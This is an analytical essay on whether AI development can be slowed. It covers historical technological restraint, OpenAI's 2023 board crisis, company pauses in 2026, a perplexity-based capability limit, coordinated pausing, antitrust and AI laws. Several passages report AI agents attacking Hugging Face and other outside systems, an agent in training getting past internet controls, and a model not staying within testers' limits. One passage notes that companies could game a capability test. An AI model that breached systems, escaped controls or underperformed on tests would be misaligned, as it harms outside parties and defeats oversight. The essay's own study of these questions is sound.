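Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that she guesses were valuable but that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons. One is a vaccine against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of it from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also notes that progress can be slow even when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a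 drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

AI Impacts, which Grace founded, has studied a few cases in more depth. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers look for situations where somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. They find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and then choose a promising one. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, lists three investigated cases (nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials) and many others, including CFCs, that are only plausible.

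In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that reluctance to run such trials for covid cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. Research ethics boards have little reason to take the risk, because people blame them when a trial goes wrong but not when a vaccine arrives late. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might be worth trillions of dollars a year and cost only billions. Scientists and activists have opposed even small experiments, and critics have then cited the lack of safety evidence as a reason not to run more.

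These are the largest sums in any of the cases, and neither technology has a perfect substitute. They would refute Barnett and colleagues' claim if it were about benefits to society, but it is about advantages to whoever adopts the technology. A vaccine maker could not have collected most of the value of ending the pandemic a month sooner, and a country that cooled the planet would have shared the benefit with everyone. AI Impacts gives this as its main reason for doubting that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and it expects developers to capture a larger share of the value from AI than from nuclear power or geoengineering.

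Social norms can make a valuable technology unattractive. A company that built an unlicensed reactor or infected people without permission would lose its reputation as well as pay a fine. Such norms are easiest to establish while a field is small, but AI research already employs many thousands of people. An outsider also may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine.

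### How far the evidence goes

Examples of restraint can't show how often restraint succeeds. Suppose half of Maas's 160 candidates are real. The success rate would be 80% if people had tried to restrain 100 technologies, but 1% if they had tried to restrain 8,000. Nobody has counted the attempts. Missing records could make an estimated success rate too high or too low, since historians may have overlooked both failed campaigns and technologies that people quietly dropped.

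Many of the technologies also had practical drawbacks. Electric cars in the early twentieth century had heavy batteries and a short range, which could be enough to explain why Americans turned away from them, though Maas suggests that they did so partly because they saw petrol cars as more masculine. Teller's giant bomb would have been hard to deliver, and several smaller ones could destroy more targets. Maas warns, however, against assuming that a technology must have been unworkable because a state gave it up.

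Some of the successes may prove to be only delays. Technology companies, for example, are now paying to restart closed nuclear plants to power data centres. AI Impacts observes that most historical pauses have lasted about fifty years, which is useful evidence about a pause of a century but weak evidence about one of a thousand years. Delay can still be valuable. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits*, going slowly today preserves the option of stopping later if people learn that the technology is too dangerous, because they can't undo a technology once it has spread. The paper also judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

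The evidence that restraint fails is also weak. Barnett and colleagues list four technologies that people could not restrain: nuclear weapons, the printing press, industrial machinery and encryption. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, all four would still fail about a quarter of the time (0.7^4). None of the governments involved was trying to do without the technology, either. Catholic monarchs licensed printers, Britain used its machines, and the American government relied on strong encryption and nuclear weapons. Governments may never have tried because these technologies were too useful, which would support the claim in a different way.

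The effect of substitutes is also hard to separate from the effect of detection. Nuclear power and CFCs had substitutes, and power stations and large sources of CFCs are hard to hide. Encryption had no substitute and was almost impossible to track. Both explanations therefore fit these cases. Nuclear and biological weapons offer a better test. Nuclear weapons have no military substitute, but making them requires large facilities and rare materials, and most states that considered them stopped. A nuclear power had a substitute for biological weapons, but they were easy to hide, and the Soviet Union built them in secret. In this comparison, detection predicts the outcome better than substitutes do. Two cases aren't conclusive, especially as alliances also held back the spread of nuclear weapons, but they are a reason to doubt that AI's usefulness alone decides whether anyone can restrain it.

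None of these technologies was as broadly useful as AI might be. Nuclear weapons are useful in war, but not for writing software or designing drugs. Printing is perhaps the closest comparison. Muslims in the Ottoman Empire did not begin printing books in Arabic script until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the sultans had banned it or whether readers and scribes preferred manuscripts. If there was a ban, it lasted far longer than the substitutability claim would predict, but it covered only one empire, and the rest of Europe kept printing.

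The dangers of AI may also differ in kind. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a country that builds half as many removes about half of the danger. If a single powerful AI system could threaten the whole world, limiting the number of owners to nine instead of twenty, as happened with nuclear weapons, would not be enough to prevent a disaster. It could still delay one, and it might be enough for dangers that grow with the number of systems in use.

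The table compares the main cases. The entries for advantage are rough judgements of what potential users could expect at the time.

| Technology | Advantage to the user | Substitutes | Who could build it | Ease of detection | Restraint and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, within years | Few | Dozens of laboratories | Moderate | Seven-month pause, then lasting safety rules |
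| Human cloning | Small or very slow | Ordinary reproduction, fertility treatment | A few skilled teams | Low | 30 years so far |
| Germline editing | Small for most parents | Embryo testing | Many laboratories | Low | Known breach in 2018, few imitators |
| Nuclear power | Large in 1973 forecasts | Coal, gas | Many countries | High | About 50 years in the US, now weakening |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large and quick | None, apart from allies' protection | Dozens of states | Fairly high | Nine owners, more than 50 years after the treaty |
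| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons, for some states | Many states | Low | No documented interstate attack since 1975, but a large secret programme |
| CFCs | Moderate | Partly developed after the rules | A few dozen producers | High | Nearly complete phase-out since 1987 |
| Strong encryption | Large and quick | None | Anyone with a computer | Very low | Export limits mostly gone by 2000 |
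| Textile machinery | Large, within years | Hand labour | Skilled mechanics | Low | Ban of 1774–1843, copied in America by 1790 |
| Mirror bacteria | Small so far | Chemical synthesis | Nobody yet | Unknown | Less than two years, untested |

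## What AI companies and their staff can change

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. It had the legal right to dismiss him, but five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had left the board.

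### How the staff overruled the board

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and had broad rights to use its technology. Within three days of the dismissal, it offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board stepped down. Many had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Others were loyal to Altman or angry that the board would not explain itself. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, also signed the employees' letter.

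On a structural account, OpenAI's board was bound to lose. It controlled who held the title of chief executive, but the company's value lay in people who could leave and in technology that Microsoft could already use. If the board had let the company collapse, much of the work would probably have continued at Microsoft.

One explanation focuses on decisions that people could have made differently. The directors told the staff almost nothing, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made his offer before most people understood what had happened. Fewer employees might have signed the letter threatening to leave if the board had explained itself in detail or Microsoft had made its offer later. The incentives explain why the threat was so powerful, but they don't fully explain why nearly everybody made it.

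The episode is a poor test of whether a board could slow AI development, because this board wasn't clearly trying to. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about safety or the pace of development. The board also kept its formal power, though the events of 2023 may discourage future directors from using it. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business.

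Employees who leave a few at a time have much less influence. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, left in May 2024 after complaining that the company was putting new products ahead of safety, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Altman and Brockman replied with a long statement promising more safety research. Leike went to work for Anthropic, whose reputation for caution had helped it recruit from rivals.

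### The race to the top

Amodei believes this kind of recruitment can improve the whole industry. In what he calls the "race to the top", a company that adopts a responsible practice gains staff, customers or good publicity, and its rivals copy the practice to avoid falling behind. Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

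The six companies each test a product for two weeks. If one company's example led each week of testing to also attract researchers worth $1.5 million to the company doing it, all six managers would add a third week, just as they would under the liability law.

However, this works only for practices that candidates and customers want and can see. Most people who apply to a frontier AI company want to build frontier AI. They may like that it tests its models carefully, but few will choose an employer because it has stopped training models.

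Amodei's main evidence is his own account of conversations with job candidates, which outsiders can't check. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. The public record offers some support for the theory. Anthropic published a policy linking safeguards to its models' capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so the companies might have written them anyway.

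Amodei accepts that his strategy, the race to the top, has a drawback. It works best when the most careful company is also the leader, but a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is not worth it if even the best practices are inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, Anthropic could still set an example from second place.

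Another criticism is that Anthropic makes the race respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who says that if a company so worried about AI is building it, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". The size of either effect is hard to estimate because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

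### A promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The policy had some effect on releases. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, as Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) recounts. Amodei ordered more tests, even though he was completing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion and rivals were about to release their own models. After almost a week, the team decided that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

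A company gives up much less by delaying for a week than by halting training indefinitely. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

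The change is evidence against the race-to-the-top theory, at least for expensive practices. The promise to pause was among Anthropic's most distinctive commitments, and job candidates and customers could easily see it. If the benefit to Anthropic's reputation had been large enough, rivals should have copied the promise and Anthropic should have kept it. Instead, both companies made their restraint depend on what others did.

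In June, Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development, Scientific American reported. In an assurance game, a well-meaning company should promise to hold back if others do, as Anthropic did that month. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches post by a software developer, is too dismissive in calling this a pledge that Anthropic never has to keep, because one rival will always refuse. But such a promise is worth little until the companies can check on one another.

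### What the companies held back in 2026

Anthropic still restrained itself after dropping the promise, and OpenAI also interrupted its work several times that year. The table lists the main cases.

| Restraint | Trigger | Scope | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | The model's hacking ability | General release | February to June | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
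| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning aimed at products, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic's August pause | Came after its models breached outside systems during tests | Riskier reinforcement learning and external hacking tests | Several weeks | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent in training got past internet controls | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards | "Real competitive cost", by OpenAI's account |
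| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Release planned for October | Indefinite | Lost sales, amount unknown |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No single incident | Pre-training | At least six weeks, from November to January | Part of its lead |

Most of these restraints followed a problem inside the company. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, did not reliably stay within the limits testers had set. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the release a day before its annual developer conference.

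The companies estimated their own sacrifices and had reason to make them sound large. OpenAI's statement about its September pause, reported in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, gives no figure. Brockman said OpenAI had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead. A delay also sets a company back further when progress is faster. If METR is right that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before,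 six weeks of progress in late 2026 equaled about twelve weeks at the earlier pace. But the company lost less than six weeks' progress, since it could keep improving its existing models with post-training.

Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic could tell whether the pause happened, because nobody else saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. However, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement can bring legal penalties. Tech Trenches accepts this as a reason to believe that Anthropic rescheduled something.

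Investors didn't seem to mind Amodei's announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. But the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the shares also joined a major stock index the same day, which forced some funds to buy them.

### Whether rivals slowed down too

Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models while Anthropic was delaying its next model. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

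These releases show that Google did not hold back finished models. They are much weaker evidence of whether it slowed its training, because a company usually starts training a model months before releasing it. Google probably began work on at least some of the Gemini 4 models before Amodei called for slower progress in September. A better comparison would use the dates each company started its training runs, but the companies don't publish them.

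The companies that called for restraint also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that made the same observation about OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers therefore saw no slowdown that autumn, but the launches don't prove that anybody was insincere, because a company can slow its training and still release what it has already built.

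Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but expected research to continue. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would protect the public from misuse of the newest models but would not stop companies from using those models to build better ones.

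The evidence from 2026 suggests that companies can delay their own models by weeks or months, even under strong competition, and that a serious failure makes them more willing to do so. There is no sign yet that one company's delay leads its rivals to delay theirs.

### What employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of several companies tried to address this problem together in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted an international effort to develop ways to slow AI later, not an immediate slowdown. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement.

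Company leaders signed the statement too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help create common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters in an assurance game because a company that privately favours restraint will still hurry if it thinks its rivals don't. After the statement, each company knew that senior people at the others were worried too. But signing requires little sacrifice, so rivals learn less from it than they would from an actual delay.

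The events of 2023 suggest that employees could demand more. OpenAI's staff prevailed because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once and another employer was ready to take them. A walkout for slower development would be harder to organise, because competitors would hire anyone who left a single company, so employees of several companies would have to refuse the same work together. Many would also be risking valuable shares.

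A single resignation can still attract attention. Romero thinks worries about AI safety became mainstream in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly explained why. This may have made it easier for Amodei to call for slower progress a few days later. Romero thinks Amodei's proposal will probably fail, however, because governments oppose it.

### Amodei's three steps

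In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception, so researchers had little to study. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how alignment fails, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

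His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps can overlap. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would too.

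Inviting inspectors is a better example of a race to the top than the promise to pause. The practice is visible and fairly cheap, and a competitor matched it within hours. But OpenAI had its own strong reason to invite inspectors, since its agents had attacked another company two months earlier.

Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports his view that older safety policies focused too much on finished models and not enough on what happens during development. A company can do this kind of work alone, and it would have been useful before the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

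### Inspectors inside the companies

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to officials whom regulators place inside large banks. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. According to The Indian Express, evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, access badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly similar to those of its risk-assessment staff.

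The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, which makes evaluators important to any agreement on pace. An evaluator with access to schedules and computing logs could confirm when Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training and when it began. The same logs would show whether anyone had used a new model for research during the 14-day waiting period.

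Evaluators have had less access than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in and done useful work with them, but have held back part of the access they promised, largely to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also can't always publish what they see, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed. In such cases a rival or regulator has to rely on the evaluator's summary, so the evaluator's independence matters a great deal.

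*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, questions that independence. It says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with such a large contract has an obvious reason not to upset the company that pays it. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, which regulators try to limit with professional rules and penalties. AI companies could instead all contribute to a fund that pays the evaluators, and an outside party could decide which evaluator each company gets.

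### A limit on how well a model predicts

Inspectors, even honest ones, need something to measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to make models above a certain capability level until they have better ways to monitor such models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests basing the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

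A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. To test it, researchers use text that was not in its training data and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually followed. For N tokens, the average loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is exp(L). Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Its loss is 0.77 and its perplexity is about 2.15, which means that it was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

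Pachocki reports the loss, which he calls log-perplexity, on a sample of OpenAI's code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects more new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He has not yet proposed a number for the limit.

Many existing rules use compute, but a limit on compute misses gains in algorithmic efficiency. A limit on perplexity would catch any of those gains that improved the model's predictions.

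Loss scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, because the companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 800 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. They would also need a shared test that no company had trained on, which an outside evaluator could keep secret.

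Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length. A company that reached a perplexity limit could therefore still make its models much more capable in other ways. Pachocki acknowledges this and wants to use perplexity alongside other measurements.

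Another difficulty is that some of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every token, and researchers don't know how much. Reducing the loss from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. The same change in loss might therefore correspond to very different changes in capability, which would make it hard to know in advance where a safe limit lies.

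A limit might also make companies want to look less capable on the test, whereas they try to look as capable as possible on an ordinary benchmark. A company could easily do this, for example by leaving some text of the kind used in the test out of its training data. Evaluators would therefore have to examine the training process as well as the score.

In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says that the companies' scores are not comparable. The first objection does not address Pachocki's proposal, which is to use the score as a measure of general capability, not accuracy.

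OpenAI took a risk by publishing the scores. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers usually take more risks when they know how close their rivals are, and Pachocki admits that competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands. The information will help the companies enforce a limit if they agree on one, but otherwise OpenAI may have made the race slightly more dangerous. The figures also suggest that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a limited step, since less than two months later OpenAI reported scores for GPT-6.2 and for an even better internal model.

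### Pausing together

Pachocki's limit would apply before anybody found a particular danger. An older proposal would make companies stop when one of them finds one. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), describe a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and releasing similar models.
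3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume work when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

During the pause, the companies would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. They could not restrict access to any model whose weights they had released publicly.

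The third step improves developers' incentives. A developer that has to stop alone when it finds a danger loses customers to its rivals, so it has a reason not to look very hard. It wouldn't fall behind if its rivals stopped too. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a joint pause. Companies might pause voluntarily under public pressure, or make a formal agreement with one another. They might all hire the same auditor, which would tell the others when one company's model failed. Or the law might require them to test and pause.

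The summer of 2026 showed roughly how voluntary pauses work. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training, and every other developer heard about it in the news. Anthropic paused some of its work in August, but its models had also breached outside systems, so it may not have been responding to OpenAI's failure. The industry as a whole did not pause, and nobody had agreed in advance that it should.

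Alaga and Schuett don't specify what counts as failing a test or which models are similar enough to include. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This is easy to agree with because each expert can decide what "sufficiently" means. Companies would have to agree on a threshold before a test, because afterwards a company whose model had failed would want a high one and its rivals might want a low one.

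### When an agreement is illegal

American companies also have a legal reason to be careful about pausing together. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it can be fined heavily, and their executives can go to prison. A court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Existing exemptions, such as a law that protects some joint research projects, would cover only part of what the companies want to do.

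Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to slow down. In 1969, the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that would reduce pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. Safety is also a weak defence. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim.

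Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman said that companies could start without a waiver. He is right about much of the work, because each company can invite evaluators, write safety cases, publish its scores and delay its own models without agreeing anything with a competitor. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a shared auditor might also reduce the legal risk, because the companies would not have to negotiate directly with one another. The waiver matters most for a common limit, which each company would accept only if the others did.

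Critics think the legal obstacles to such an agreement are justified. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because the established companies could afford the new requirements and their smaller challengers could not. An agreement could also help the leaders because, if they all trained new models less often, they would save billions of dollars and keep most of their customers.

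These are good reasons to distrust an agreement that the companies write and enforce themselves, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. Plimsoll's load line also benefited careful shipowners, and it still kept overloaded ships in port. The risk of a cartel would be smaller if a public agency approved the limit and published its reasons, and if the limit applied only to frontier models, so that a newcomer could catch up without meeting it. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to ask the government together for a rule that they could not lawfully agree on in private.

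## What laws can change

A law can bind all competing companies at once, which they can't lawfully do by private agreement. In the example of the two developers, an expected penalty above 2 made care the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither company had to fear being the only careful one. Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as in aviation and medicine. He thinks self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

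This works only if somebody enforces the law and it covers every developer whose carelessness matters. If a law bound only five of the six companies in the testing example, the public's safety would still depend on the sixth.

Governments can require developers to disclose what they do, submit to audits, pay for the harm they cause, or get permission before they train or release a model. They can also ban a kind of model. The table gives the status of the main measures as of early December 2026.

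| Measure | What it relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure, incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure, incident reports | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Testing, incident reports, power to withdraw models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
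| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits, incident reports | House bill, under revision |
| Amodei's five principles | Testing, power to block models | Outline for a federal law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, pause, federal approval | Bill before Congress |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### Disclosure

A disclosure law works through the people who read the disclosures, without forbidding any model. Customers can avoid a careless company, legislators can learn what needs regulating, and rivals can become more confident that others are taking precautions, which matters in an assurance game.

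California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. These developers must publish a yearly framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

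California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One likely reason is that it treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Although SB 53 was narrower, it also lost provisions on safety and liability after the industry lobbied against them (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*).

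New York's law changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After negotiations with the governor, the limits fell to $1 million and $3 million. The Illinois law also focuses on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

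Developers can also comply with a disclosure law without revealing much. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and fears that companies will give the state one document and work from another. A less cynical explanation is that SB 53 lets the state penalise a developer for breaking the promises in its framework, so a sensible lawyer will advise the company to promise as little as the law allows. Independent audits would help only if the auditors could check more than the company's promises.

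### How much a fine matters

The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. For a developer that earns $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
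| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

Suppose the developer can release a model a month early by skipping some tests, and that this is worth $1 billion to it. Neither state fine would deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. The EU fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying the maximum was above two-thirds. If the early release were worth only $100 million, a 7% chance would be enough.

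A company that breaks these laws by publishing a false safety report may lose customers or face lawsuits from its investors, in addition to fines. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. If a quarter of the developer's revenue came from Europe and depended on that model, the developer would lose about $1 billion in revenue for each month the model was off the market.

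### Europe's first enforcement

The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, have outside experts test the models, and report serious incidents. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

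On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks on other organisations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Even when the law requires developers to report incidents, they can't report those they haven't noticed.

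It is also unclear whether the Act covers these attacks. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

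The official's reading would give companies a reason to keep their models contained, but it would let the Commission act only after containment had failed. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. SB 53 has a related weakness. It requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state, but it would not have required OpenAI to report the worst known incident of 2026.

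### Audits and liability

Requiring audits raises the chance of catching violations, because someone other than the developer checks its work. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan introduced the main bill of this kind in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is revising it to require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement. The main weakness of most audit schemes is that the company chooses and pays its auditor, so it can look for a lenient one.

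SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private organisations to audit and certify AI models. In the original version, a certified developer would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm from the model. Developers would therefore have a reason to seek certification, but certifiers would also have a reason to compete for customers by lowering their standards. Amodei took the opposite position in his November essay, writing that complying with regulation should not protect a company from liability if it failed to take reasonable care.

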